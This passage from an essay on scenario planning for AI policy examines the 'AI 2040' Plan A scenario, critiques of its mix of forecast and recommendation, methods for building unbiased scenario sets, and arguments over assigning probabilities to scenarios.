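| The US does little to regulate AI at home before the deal | Assumption | Kokotajlo neither recommends nor expects this order of events |
| The US offers China a verified slowdown | Recommendation | The authors are advising US policymakers |
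| China accepts | Conditional forecast | It depends on the offer, and Washington cannot decide it |
| Companies publish almost all their AI research | Recommendation | It is one of the four principles |
| Each government becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power | Conditional forecast | It is an expected result of declarations and inspections |
| The economy grows by about 50% in 2032 | Conditional forecast | It comes from the authors' economic model, with the deal in place |
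| Americans receive a far larger dividend than foreigners | Part recommendation, part conditional forecast | The authors want a dividend but not this ratio |
| People hand over control to AI systems in 2040 | Unclear | The rule explains the date but not the decision |

The authors' rule does not fit the first three rows. The countries make their deal in 2029, so it cannot affect the 2028 election, and the claim about the election must be either a forecast of what will happen anyway or an assumption made for the story. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the authors are not confident in the claim but that current trends make it look likely, which is how people talk about forecasts. The claim is also one of the few in the story that anyone will be able to check soon.

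Co-authors can need different labels for the same claim, as with the use of 2030 in this scenario. Kokotajlo explained that the group wants its scenarios to cover a range of dates and had already used 2027, so it chose 2030 for this one. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, has 2030 as his median, so for him the claim is close to a forecast. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence sooner and is only assuming 2030. The event assigned to that year also needs checking, because the sources differ. The launch post by the AI Futures Project puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing, whereas Hamamoto reports that the chapter on an unrestrained race has AI automating coding in early 2030 and reaching superintelligence in early 2031.

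Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the third row. In the story, the US takes no major action on AI until it makes a deal with China. He told 80,000 Hours that he wishes the story had shown the US regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it, because that would be more plausible and a better strategy. So he now thinks the published order is neither what the US should do nor what it would probably do, though a reader who applied the rule in July would have had to classify it as one or the other.

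China's acceptance of a deal is hard to classify. Axios' *First look* (2026), a news report from the day of the launch, says the authors "recommend an international deal between all major world powers", which makes China's signature sound like part of the advice. But a US president can only offer the deal. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a commentator on AI policy, defends China's acceptance as a prediction. It argues that China is on course to lose the race, that losing would be terrible for it, and that its leaders will come to see this as AI improves.

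Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that any major deal with China seems unlikely. The two statements are compatible, because

P(deal) = P(US makes a serious offer) × P(China accepts | US makes a serious offer)

If the chance of an offer is 15% and the chance that China accepts one is 60%, the chance of a deal is only 9%. These figures are illustrative, though 9% happens to fall within the 5–20% that the authors give for something like Plan A being adopted. Someone who reads the argument about China's interests and concludes that a deal is likely has forgotten that an offer must be made first.

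Some of the most important assumptions may not appear in the text. One reader commented on the AI Futures Project's launch post that the story depends on political leaders seeing AI and the rivalry with China as a single problem by 2028, as many AI safety researchers do. The same reader thought it odd that the US government never takes over the AI companies, since it would have strong political motives to do so. Labeling only the sentences on the page misses these assumptions, so the reader also has to ask at each important step what else would have to be true.

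It also helps to record which version of a text the labels refer to, because the authors have revised this one since July, and two people could argue for some time before noticing that their figures differ. According to 80,000 Hours, only 8% of Americans have paid work in 2036–37. Hamamoto, who read an October version, gives an employment rate of 17% for 2038. The difference may come from a revision or from two ways of counting.

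### The unequal dividend

When Rodriguez asked for a case that the rule does not settle, Kokotajlo chose the citizens' dividend. According to Hamamoto, every American adult receives $45,000 in 2032, while people in other countries receive an average of $1,200. In 2035, the amounts are about $1 million and $9,000. The American payment is therefore about 38 times the foreign average in 2032 and about 110 times in 2035.

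The authors do not think this is fair. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they recommend a dividend with some foreign aid attached. They then considered how much aid a government would realistically give, concluded that foreigners would get less, and wrote that into the story. They would prefer more foreign aid, and Kokotajlo thinks the payments should be equal in the long run.

The story combines a recommendation (the US should pay a dividend and share some of it abroad) with a conditional forecast (if it does, it will share very little). It leaves out the authors' preference, which is equal payments in the long run. According to Hamamoto, the authors describe the unequal amounts as "a concession to political reality". Without that remark, a reader could reasonably conclude that they consider an American worth 110 foreigners, and an official who copied the figures into a bill would be treating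 a pessimistic guess about politics as a recommendation.

Kokotajlo said there were too many such cases to go through. He felt "a bit bad" because the team had noticed the problem before the launch and taken some steps to fix it, but "could have been more clear". He thought a later launch might have given them time to do more.

### Ngo's objection to the optimistic forecast

Richard Ngo thinks the problem with *AI 2040* is its format. The AI Futures Project had paid him as a part-time consultant, mostly to criticise the scenario and suggest improvements, and then asked him for an essay on his remaining objections, to appear at the launch. The essay describes *AI 2040* as an "optimistic forecast", something between a forecast and a set of recommendations. Ngo grants that this format can show how the many details of a good future might fit together. But he objects that the authors left out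 some possibilities because they are undesirable and others because they are implausible, so readers cannot tell which of the remaining details the authors want and which they included only for realism.

Ngo disclosed the payment and warned readers not to treat the essay as fully unbiased, though the project did not review it before publication. Payment might make a critic go easy on a client, so it is no reason to discount criticism this blunt. If someone who had worked on the scenario for months thought the text left the authors' wishes unclear, newcomers will probably find them even harder to make out.

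Like Ngo, Zvi Mowshowitz complained about the plan. His *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* includes the mixing of realistic prediction with aspiration in a list of objections. Scott Alexander, who rewrote some of the plan's sections, calls it "a wish list" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), but that description doesn't quite fit, because the plan includes a dividend that its authors consider unfair.

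Ngo's main example is the ending, in which people hand over control of the world to AI systems in 2040. Ngo asks whether this is the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one that people could most easily be persuaded to aim for. Ngo would want a far slower handover. In the story, the science of making AI trustworthy matures in 2038 and the handover begins two years later, which gives most people no time to understand what is happening or agree to it. Readers can't tell whether the authors share this view but decided that nothing slower was feasible.

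The authors' rule partly settles this. Under Plan A, according to 80,000 Hours, the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers have not worked out how to make AI systems safe. So the recommendation is to wait until they have, and 2040 is a conditional forecast of how long that would take. A reader who dislikes the date can disagree with the forecast and still accept the advice. But readers can't tell from the rule whether the authors think people *should* hand over control once AI systems deserve trust, or only that they would. Kokotajlo's comments on the ending suggest some doubt. He said part of him thinks they should have left out the more alarming material, and he hopes readers who dislike it will come up with something they prefer.

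Ngo also doubts that anyone wants change as fast as the story describes, with five centuries of progress in five years. The speed is partly a political choice, so the authors couldn't fully answer him by saying that it is a prediction and nobody has to want it. Governments in the story limit economic growth to one doubling a year by capping computing power and letting countries trade their shares, and they could presumably enforce a lower cap. Readers can't tell from the cap whether the authors favour it or believed that nobody would accept less growth.

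Behind both examples is the question of how optimistic to be. An author of an optimistic forecast has to decide how much better than the expected future the story should be, and Ngo calls this an inherently political choice. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours how the team made it. They ruled out proposals that they could not imagine any government adopting, and from the rest they chose what they thought best, not what was most likely. This means that even the items labelled "recommendation" are compromises. An official who would be willing to go further than Plan A cannot learn from the text whether the authors would approve. Ngo worries that, by presenting their compromise as the hopeful case, the authors help to make anything better look unrealistic. (Ngo makes a related point about talk of a race with China, which may help to bring one about.)

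*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* addresses this criticism, which Krier had repeated. It regrets not better separating the descriptive from the normative, but calls the blurring "an inherent difficulty of the format". It adds that other ways of recommending AI policy are worse, because most policy papers let their writers avoid making any real claims about the future.

They are right about many policy papers. Someone who calls for "international cooperation on AI" without describing any steps can't be wrong about the steps. But the remark about the dividend shows that authors can use this format and still tell readers where politics changed what they wrote. The team could have added a similar note about the handover and the growth cap. Kokotajlo's comment about delaying the launch also suggests that lack of time was a bigger obstacle than the format. Notes in the story would probably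 help more than a separate supplement, since that is where people meet the claims. Kokotajlo complained that many critics had not read even the story.

Ngo suggested the more drastic remedy of deleting every date after the deal, arguing that the pace from then on would depend on things nobody can predict, such as how quickly safety research goes and what citizens vote for. That would stop people from summarising the plan as "hand over power to AI by 2040", but readers could no longer tell whether the authors expect the research to take three years or thirty. It might be better to take the dates out of the title and chapter headings and give them as ranges in a table of conditional forecasts. Larsen came close to this when he described a slowdown of "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" to Axios.

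### Scenario scrutiny

Although stories can cause confusion, AI Futures Project used one for its policy advice, partly to test the advice. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a blog post the group published before the launch, urges anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better, asking at every step what happens next. The group calls this practice scenario scrutiny and describes six weaknesses it can expose. It thinks many proposals fail when their authors try it.

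Some proposals turn out to be little more than pleasant words, which the post calls "applause lights". A person who wants countries to develop advanced AI together and democratically may find they have no proposal yet when they try to write down who votes on what. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy, such as recommending retraining programmes because workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines generally found new kinds of work. Anyone writing a story in which AI can do all office work has to explain what jobs the office workers move to, and how long it takes before AI and robots can do those jobs too.

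A plan can also stop too early. Many people want the US to beat China to human-level AI, but they rarely describe what the US would do next. If China is a year behind, the US could use that year to sabotage China's projects, bargain with China or enjoy the economic growth, and a strategy that leaves out this choice is incomplete.

Optimistic assumptions are harder to spot, particularly when somebody in the story fails to act in their own interest for no apparent reason. For example, countries that sign a treaty to slow AI down will probably look for ways to cheat. The post tells authors to ask whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone is already doing what serves them best, given what everyone else is doing. One reader objected that political leaders often act out of pride or on a whim. The post allows for people who act against their interests, as long as the author explains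 why. *AI 2040* describes how public debate brings a deal within reach, but it assumes that the president decides to pursue it.

Examining a plan closely can also show that it misses the main problem. The post's example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a US company has an AI system that makes its research 50 times as fast, doesn't know whether it can trust the system, and has a Chinese competitor two months behind. The company may lose control of its AI if it continues, but it loses its lead if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit probably won't determine which it chooses. According to the post, such a law might still help as part of a larger package, or in a future where the main danger is people misusing AI.

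The remaining weakness is inconsistency, and here the test changed the plan in *AI 2040*. The scenario's writers wanted the US and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While drafting, they realised that the agreement would be much harder to make robust without technology for checking what the other side's chips were doing, and that much of this technology did not exist. They therefore added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and also changed what they wanted governments to do in the present.

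Kokotajlo has since told 80,000 Hours that the countries could start today by sending people into each other's data centres to check that the chips are switched off, but they would lose everything those chips could have earned until new data centres were ready, which might take 6 to 18 months. So the technology isn't strictly necessary, but developing it early would save a great deal of money. This is a single example, reported by the people who invented the method. Still, they found a specific flaw that a list of principles would probably have hidden, and they fixed it before publishing.

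In their "three miracles" scenario, Shell's planners used the same idea against a future they doubted. An author may scrutinize a favored plan less strictly.

The AI Futures Project points out that a policy that passes the test may still be a bad one. The post compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract. A client can sensibly reject any builder who has no blueprint, but having one is not enough to win the job.

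Passing is even weaker evidence that the policy is likely. It shows that at least one path to success has no absurd steps. Suppose the path has eight steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. A reader who checks them one by one will find each step likely, but the chance of all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The policy could also come about in other ways, so it is more likely than the story, but the story doesn't show how much more likely.

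The group's tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems, have a similar limit. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 10 of roughly 100 exercises tested Plan A, and these began with the US and China having already agreed informally to something like it. Players can learn how such a deal might fail, but not how likely the governments are to make that initial agreement.

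The AI Futures Project acknowledges in its post that writing a scenario can make the writers too confident. They may feel surer of their views while still being confused about parts they skipped, and describing events in detail may make those events seem more likely, as picturing an election result did for Carroll's students. The project suggests having outsiders review the story and favouring policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

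It also advises people who propose smaller policies to find a story in which the policy makes a difference, then ask how likely that story is and how far they had to depart from their usual expectations to reach it. The same questions are useful for large plans, and Kokotajlo has answered them for Plan A. He told 80,000 Hours that a major deal with China and a significant slowdown by the companies both seem unlikely, and that total research transparency, which he argued for more strongly than his co-authors did, is probably the least likely of all.

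## Choosing a set of scenarios that does not favour one path

Even with every claim labelled, a single story describes only one possible future. Planners usually write several scenarios to see how a decision would turn out in each. This comparison helps only if they choose the scenarios fairly. Someone who favours a treaty can easily write four scenarios in which signing it is the sensible choice, and may not notice that they have.

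### The standard procedure

Most scenario exercises follow roughly the same steps, and a small group of experts usually works through them in a workshop. In a made-up example, the digital ministry of a mid-sized European country is considering building a public data centre for AI.

The group starts by stating the decision and its date, so that it can identify which futures matter. If the question is "Should we commit €2 billion to a data centre by the end of 2027?", a war over Taiwan matters, for instance, because most of the chips would come from there. A broad question such as "What will AI mean for us?" sets no limit on which futures to consider.

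Next, the group separates what the ministry controls from what it does not. The ministry sets its budget and decides who may use the machines, but it can't decide whether the US and China sign a deal to slow AI. The group leaves the ministry's own choices out of the scenarios, because if a scenario already contains a successful data centre, nobody can use it to test whether building one is wise.

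The group then lists the forces that could shape the result, such as chip supply, energy prices, American export rules and the speed of AI progress. Some are close to settled, like the flood in Wack's example, and belong in every scenario. From the rest, the group picks those that are both very uncertain and very important for the decision. Groups often pick two, because two forces with two outcomes each give a grid of four futures. The ministry might pick whether the US and China cap computing power by 2030, and whether AI takes over most AI research by then. An advocate can do the most damage at this step, because the scenarios won't explore any question the group leaves off the grid.

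With k such forces there are 2ᵏ combinations, and more if a force can have three or four outcomes. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, thinks people can reason through the combinations directly for up to about four to six forces, but need other methods beyond that. The group describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 forces and 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured clusters in the experts' forecasts. This method probably leads planners back to futures that experts already expect.

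In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) try to leave less of the choice of scenarios to people. Their program starts from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and generates every pattern of wars that could arise among them within five events. In the resulting scenarios, five of the 15 pairs of countries are at war, including all three pairs that went to war by January 2026. But the researchers knew about those wars when they built the program, and people still have to decide which events it may use.

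Finally, the group writes three to five futures as narratives and tests them. According to the criteria Abdelwahed and colleagues take from the literature, a scenario should be plausible (it could happen, though it needn't be likely), internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should challenge what the organisation expects. The scenarios should also differ in structure, rather than being milder and stronger versions of one story.

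One future in the ministry's grid looks contradictory because the cap holds and AI takes over AI research anyway. The writers have to either drop that future or explain how it could happen, perhaps because researchers find methods that need far fewer chips. The ministry can then ask how the data centre would do in each remaining future, including those with a cap, where it might own chips that it isn't allowed to switch on.

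### The official future

Scenario planners use the term "official future" for the path an organisation assumes without saying so. A ministry that signs a ten-year lease on its offices is assuming it will need about as many staff in ten years as it does now, though perhaps nobody there has considered how much of the work AI will be doing by then.

People can defend such an assumption even after seeing alternatives. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which had long dominated American human spaceflight. In 2005 its new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of private companies and other countries' space programmes. Many of the centre's leaders thought private human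 spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected the three scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the old assumptions. SpaceX, a private company, flew NASA astronauts to the space station in 2020.

The exercise was still useful because, according to the case study, the leaders gradually adopted one of the rejected ideas, that the centre should link NASA with companies and foreign partners. One of the study's two authors had worked at NASA for more than three decades, which gave the study unusual access but makes it hard to check.

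A whole field can also have an official future. Rutting, Vervoort and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breaking out of conventions* that scenarios reflect a society's shared and mostly implicit visions of the future. People who write about AI risk may have such a vision too, perhaps one in which an American company builds superintelligence first, in about 2030.

An organisation's official future is easiest to find in the commitments it has already made. Planners can ask what would have to be true for each large contract, lease or hiring plan to make sense. Together, the answers, with dates, describe the future the organisation expects. Planners can then ask staff what they expect, separately and in writing, before anyone gives a presentation. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes lab and field studies in which showing people a real but one-sided view of the business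 environment could greatly change the scenarios they wrote. A director who opens the workshop with a talk on the organisation's outlook may have the same effect.

Once the official future is written down, planners can include it as one scenario among several and test it in the same way as the others. Shell's planners did this with their "three miracles" scenario. The official future may well pass, since business as usual is often a good guess, but people will at least know what they are assuming.

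### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios for advanced AI. According to its press release *‘Business-as-Usual’ AI future is Impossible, Warns New Scenario Analysis* (2025), many European policymakers still assumed business as usual. All five scenarios depart from that official future.

The centre's overview, *The future of AI*, arranges the scenarios on two axes: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether a single developer dominates or many compete. The full stories are in *Advanced AI*, where Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) caution that the axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate. The axes help readers navigate the scenarios, but the centre used a longer list of factors to build them.

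Each scenario runs year by year and splits into two endings. In the Plateau, progress slows until a leading company makes a last huge training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors pull out, but people have time to adapt and AI becomes an ordinary, useful tool. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, hackers strip out its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. In Big AI, a few companies dominate, and the endings differ in whether governments can still challenge them. In Diplomacy, either development continues under control or competition restarts it. The Arms Race leads either to open conflict or to a long standoff. In Take-off, AI speeds up its own development, and in one ending that development spreads across many countries.

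The paired endings make the set much harder to misread. Because they share a history, they show that the same early events can lead to very different outcomes, so a reader who sees those events happen has no reason to assume that a particular ending will follow.

The Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors and kept nine. It dropped some, such as public backlash, because they mainly act through other factors, and others, such as job losses, because they mainly result from other factors. The centre treated each of the nine as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible futures. It then removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty experts commented, none of them directly affiliated with industry. At first the arms race always ended in acute conflict, but the centre added a standoff scenario because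 reviewers thought governments might be more careful.

A single rule at the filtering stage can remove many futures. For example, the centre decided that the US and China would not start an all-out AI race unless AI could make AI research at least three times as fast. Ruling out one pair of answers like this removes 2⁷ = 128 of the 512 combinations.

Another rule excludes futures in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone, the US leads China by less than a year, and no international agreement exists. The centre seems to have meant that a company can't be both far ahead of its rivals and nearly level with them. But if a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, the American lead would be negative, and so also "less than a year". Read literally, the rule excludes a clear Chinese victory in the race, a scenario European policymakers might want to consider.

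The centre also left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It says it omitted this outcome because misuse matters more to policymakers, "not because it is unlikely". The overview mentions the benefits of downloadable models, but an official deciding whether to restrict them will find powerful ones only in scenarios where they do harm, and may conclude that they usually do.

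### The UK government's set and AI Pathways

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) separates outside conditions from the reader's own choices more strictly. It leaves out any action by the UK government, so officials can add a policy to each scenario and see whether it helps.

The office wrote its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent and implausible ones, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative among the remaining 13. The June 2026 version has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5: AI's capability, who has access to it, security, adoption, job displacement and international cooperation. AI progress slows in two of its scenarios (Slow Burn and Open Frontier), continues in two (Augmented Growth and Transformation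 Economy) and accelerates sharply in Take-Off.

Comparing the two sets shows how quickly scenarios go out of date. The Brussels centre's Plateau, in which progress has largely stalled by late 2026, no longer fits events. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that the length of software tasks leading models can finish about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In the office's own slow scenarios, progress slows only after 2028.

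Neither organisation gives its scenarios probabilities, which has its own drawbacks. But the UK office's key findings imply that some of its scenarios are more likely than others. The office expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, whereas in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at that level. An official who reads both the findings and the scenarios will reasonably treat Open Frontier as less likely than the rest.

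AI Pathways, which the Foresight Institute published in August 2025, is a normative set of two futures for 2035. In the Tool AI pathway, people get many of the benefits of advanced AI from powerful systems that assist them but have little autonomy. In the d/acc pathway, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, many groups share control and put protective technology first. In its launch post, the institute asks what it would take to reach such futures.

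*Two new AI futures mapped out*, another of the institute's announcements, more cautiously calls the scenarios "not predictions or endorsements". But the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* lists them as "positive futures with AI", and its 2025 podcast with Beatrice Erkers, one of the two writers, presents them as alternatives to a default race towards AI as capable as people. The set includes no scenario for that race, so readers can't compare it with the alternatives.

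One reader of the launch post quoted the project as saying that nearly every expert interviewed preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term. The reader had surveyed users of the forum where the post appeared, and only one of 39 had voted to ban AI agents. The two questions differ, because a ban sounds permanent and, according to a project member's reply, the experts had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution. Even so, agreement among the people a project chooses to interview is weak evidence of agreement elsewhere. The institute also posted questions about the pathways' milestones on the forecasting site Metaculus, where readers can look for probabilities separately.

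### How climate scenarios came to rely on carbon removal

A set of scenarios can make one path look settled even if every scenario in it is openly normative. In 2014, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew on hundreds of computer-generated scenarios from research teams around the world. In *Betting on negative emissions*, Sabine Fuss and colleagues (2014) looked at 116 scenarios consistent with keeping warming below 2°C. In 101 of them (87%), the world at some point after 2050 removes more carbon dioxide from the air than it emits.

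Most of these scenarios relied on growing plants, burning them for energy, and capturing and burying the carbon dioxide, a method hardly anyone had used on a large scale. It appeared so often partly because many of the models calculate the cheapest way to reach the target and discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $100 spent on carbon removal in 2070 counts as about $9 in 2020, since 100/1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 8.7. Cutting emissions immediately therefore looks expensive compared with removing them later.

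One objection was the amount of land needed, which Pete Smith and colleagues estimated in 2016 at 380 to 700 million hectares, an area larger than India, to remove 3.3 billion tonnes of carbon a year in this way. Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters (a co-author of the 2014 paper) objected the same year that governments were treating the technology as insurance when it was a gamble. If it failed, people would already have emitted the carbon, and the poorest would suffer most. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony argued in 2018 that the scenarios had helped make a speculative technology look like a normal part of climate policy.

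The modellers could reasonably defend their reliance on carbon removal, since they were not making forecasts and, after decades of rising emissions, many models produced few other routes. But the earlier scenarios relied on it so heavily partly because of the assumptions modellers had chosen to try. In 2018 Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues tried some that earlier work had mostly neglected, such as changes in diet and faster electrification. These greatly reduced the need for carbon removal, though they rarely eliminated it.

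The 87% figure is the share of model runs, not a probability, and many of those runs came from the same few models. Similarly, if nine out of ten AI scenarios contained a US–China treaty, that would show what the scenario writers had in mind but very little about how likely the two governments were to sign one.

### Whether scenario exercises improve judgement

Scenario planning has been reviewed so often that Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette published a review of the reviews in *Futures* in 2023. Good experiments on it are much rarer. Frith and Tapinos (2020) complain in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely shows how its recommended features produce results.

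Two early experiments on how scenarios affect confidence had conflicting results. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after working with scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students became more confident in their forecasts of quantities such as world population. Schoemaker's students knew more about their subject, but his experiment had no control group.

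Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are described. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, though the students rated their own decisions, which weakens this second result.

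The most useful evidence comes from *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), which reports on workshops at three American transport agencies. Company heads, government planners and other experts judged real investments in roads, railways and ports. In two of the workshops, they gave their opinions before seeing any scenarios, after working with one, and after seeing how the investments fared in all of them. At a seaport, the experts' average confidence was 81% both before and after the full exercise, although they changed about 70% of their individual judgements.

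A single scenario shifted opinions in its direction. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes favoured it, compared with 47% for all investments. When an investment was wasteful in their scenario, 69% of the changes went against it, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements. So a planner who reads only *AI 2040* will probably come to view chip inspections more favourably, unless they were already sure about them.

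Seeing several scenarios had a different effect. At a federal agency, the experts could recommend anything from building specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. The share of recommendations for specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%. The change is useful for planning under uncertainty, but modest. These workshops had no control groups, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had some of the same effect. The port's experts had also decided by vote which investments counted as useful.

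A later study, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business game in which a successful strategy stopped working. Imagining several futures helped players to switch, though the effect depended on how well they had done before. The experiments suggest that scenarios can make people less attached to a plan. Chermack and colleagues, who include Schoemaker and Phadnis, write of the method's "proven advantages", which seems too strong. None of these experiments shows that people who use scenarios predict the future better.

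### Signs of a biased set

A comfortable option in the middle is a common sign that a set of scenarios favours one path. The economist Anton Korinek, in an article that Convergence Analysis describes, offers three futures: business as usual, human-level AI in about 20 years, and human-level AI in about five. Many readers of such a set will take the middle one as the forecast, whatever the author intended. Using four scenarios removes the exact middle, but a set of five can have the same problem. The UK office added a scenario called Augmented Growth in 2026 to balance risks and opportunities. It is third of the five and has the most even scores, and it describes an economic boom, many new jobs and mostly secure AI. Officials could easily adopt it as their new official future.

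Another sign that a set of scenarios favours one path is that the policy succeeds in all of them. Convergence Analysis quotes the AI company Anthropic's plans for three cases, which depend on how hard it is to make AI safe. In the optimistic case, Anthropic's research helps developers build beneficial systems. In the intermediate case, it may be how the world avoids catastrophe, and in the pessimistic case, it helps to show that the problem has no solution. The research may well be useful in all three cases, but a case in which a safety-minded company speeds up the AI race by joining it would be a harder test of the strategy.

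Bias can also come from choosing among scenarios that other people have written. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of 24 large Australian companies that had published climate scenarios. The scenarios varied so much in their temperatures, data and assumptions that investors could hardly compare them. This left each company room to pick scenarios that made it look good.

As with carbon removal, a good check is to list the assumptions that matter most and count how many scenarios contain each one. If an assumption appears in all of them, it should be close to certain, or there should be a new scenario without it. A reader can also note which scenarios have governments adopt the favoured policy, and in which of those it fails. The Brussels centre's Diplomacy scenario does well on this test because the slowdown collapses in one of its two endings.

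Sarma and colleagues warn planners against anchoring on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", and add that preparing for inconvenient ones often produces tools that also help in easier conditions. For the 2029 deal between the US and China, a fair set would include a deal that works, a deal that collapses, a disaster without a deal, and a future in which AI turns out well without a deal, which the deal's supporters may find the hardest to write.

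## Putting probabilities on scenarios

A planner with a fair set of scenarios still has to decide how much money and attention to give each one, and that depends partly on how likely it is. Many scenario planners refuse to estimate this. The Centre for Future Generations and the UK Government Office for Science gave no odds for their AI scenarios, and Pierre Wack distrusted forecasts because managers rely on them until they fail. Others think that leaving out the odds makes readers do the hardest part of the work, which is judging how likely each scenario is.

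### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate researchers argued in 2001 about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The year before, the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century, which six teams of modellers had built around four storylines. In the most optimistic, cleaner technologies spread through a fairly equal world with low population growth, and atmospheric carbon dioxide still reaches twice its pre-industrial level by 2100, compared with three times that level in a future that runs on fossil fuels. The panel described all 40 as "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence".

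In May 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to emissions scenarios that came without probabilities. He argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) that anyone who wants to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. If the experts who wrote the scenarios give no odds, the people who use them have to supply their own, usually with less knowledge. That July, for example, a team calculating a probability distribution for future warming assumed that 35 of the emissions scenarios were equally likely.

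Giving scenarios equal probabilities produces different results depending on how they are grouped. The modellers had four storylines but six scenario groups, because they split one storyline into three according to its energy technology. The fossil-fuel future is one of those three. Someone who gives all six groups the same chance puts it at 1/6, or 17%. Someone with the same evidence who gives the four storylines the same chance, then splits that storyline's share equally among its three groups, puts it at 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, or 8%.

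Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied to this kind of demand the same month in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. Nakicenovic had led the work on the panel's scenarios. The two wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of trying to guess which was most likely.

There are several reasons not to put probabilities on emissions scenarios. The 21st century will happen only once, so nobody can count how often it turns out one way or another. Emissions depend on choices people have not made yet, and some people will choose differently after reading the scenarios. Analysts also leave out things they don't know about, and the IPCC report describes such gaps as "in principle, non-quantifiable and irreducible".

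The objection that a century happens only once seems weak. An election also happens only once, and Tetlock's tournaments showed that people can give useful probabilities for such events, which researchers can score once they have enough forecasts. The point about gaps is better, but it only justifies reserving some probability for futures that nobody has described. It doesn't show that the described futures are equally likely, or that a planner should treat them that way.

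Whether to put a probability on a choice depends on who is reading the scenario. A US president deciding whether to offer China a deal shouldn't treat the offer as a matter of chance. A European ministry doesn't control that decision, so it needs to estimate how likely the offer is.

Wack worried that managers would fix on a number, and he may well have been right. But managers who get no number may fix on the most vivid story instead, and the experiments on imagination suggest that vividness is a poor guide to likelihood. Wack's own team also gave up its neutrality once it was sure that oil prices would rise. On balance, Schneider's side has the better case, at least where somebody has to make a decision before the answer is known. The estimates will be rough, and a planner can show this by giving a range.

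Some climate researchers later combined the two approaches by assigning no odds to the storylines but estimating a range of probabilities for emissions within each one. An AI analyst could likewise estimate when superintelligence would arrive with a US–China deal and without one, but decline to say how likely the deal is. This is useful to the two governments, because they decide whether there will be a deal. Everyone else most needs the probability of a deal, which this approach omits.

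### Scoblic and Tetlock's question clusters

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a different way to combine scenarios with forecasts in "A Better Crystal Ball" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020). Scenario planners can describe distant futures but have no good way to tell which one is coming. Forecasters have a record of accuracy, but mostly on questions that close within about a year. Scoblic and Tetlock therefore want planners to write the scenarios first, then break each into a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would indicate whether the world is heading towards it. Forecasters put probabilities on those questions, and the organisers score the forecasts as the answers come in.

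To see how a short-range question can bear on a distant future, suppose a planner gives the 2029 deal a 10% chance. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) One question in the cluster is "Will the US and Chinese governments sign a joint text on testing AI systems by the end of 2027?" The planner thinks there is a 60% chance of such a text if the countries are heading for a deal, and a 20% chance if they are not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives,

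P(deal | text) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

If 2027 ends without a text, the same calculation gives 0.04 / 0.76, or about 5%.

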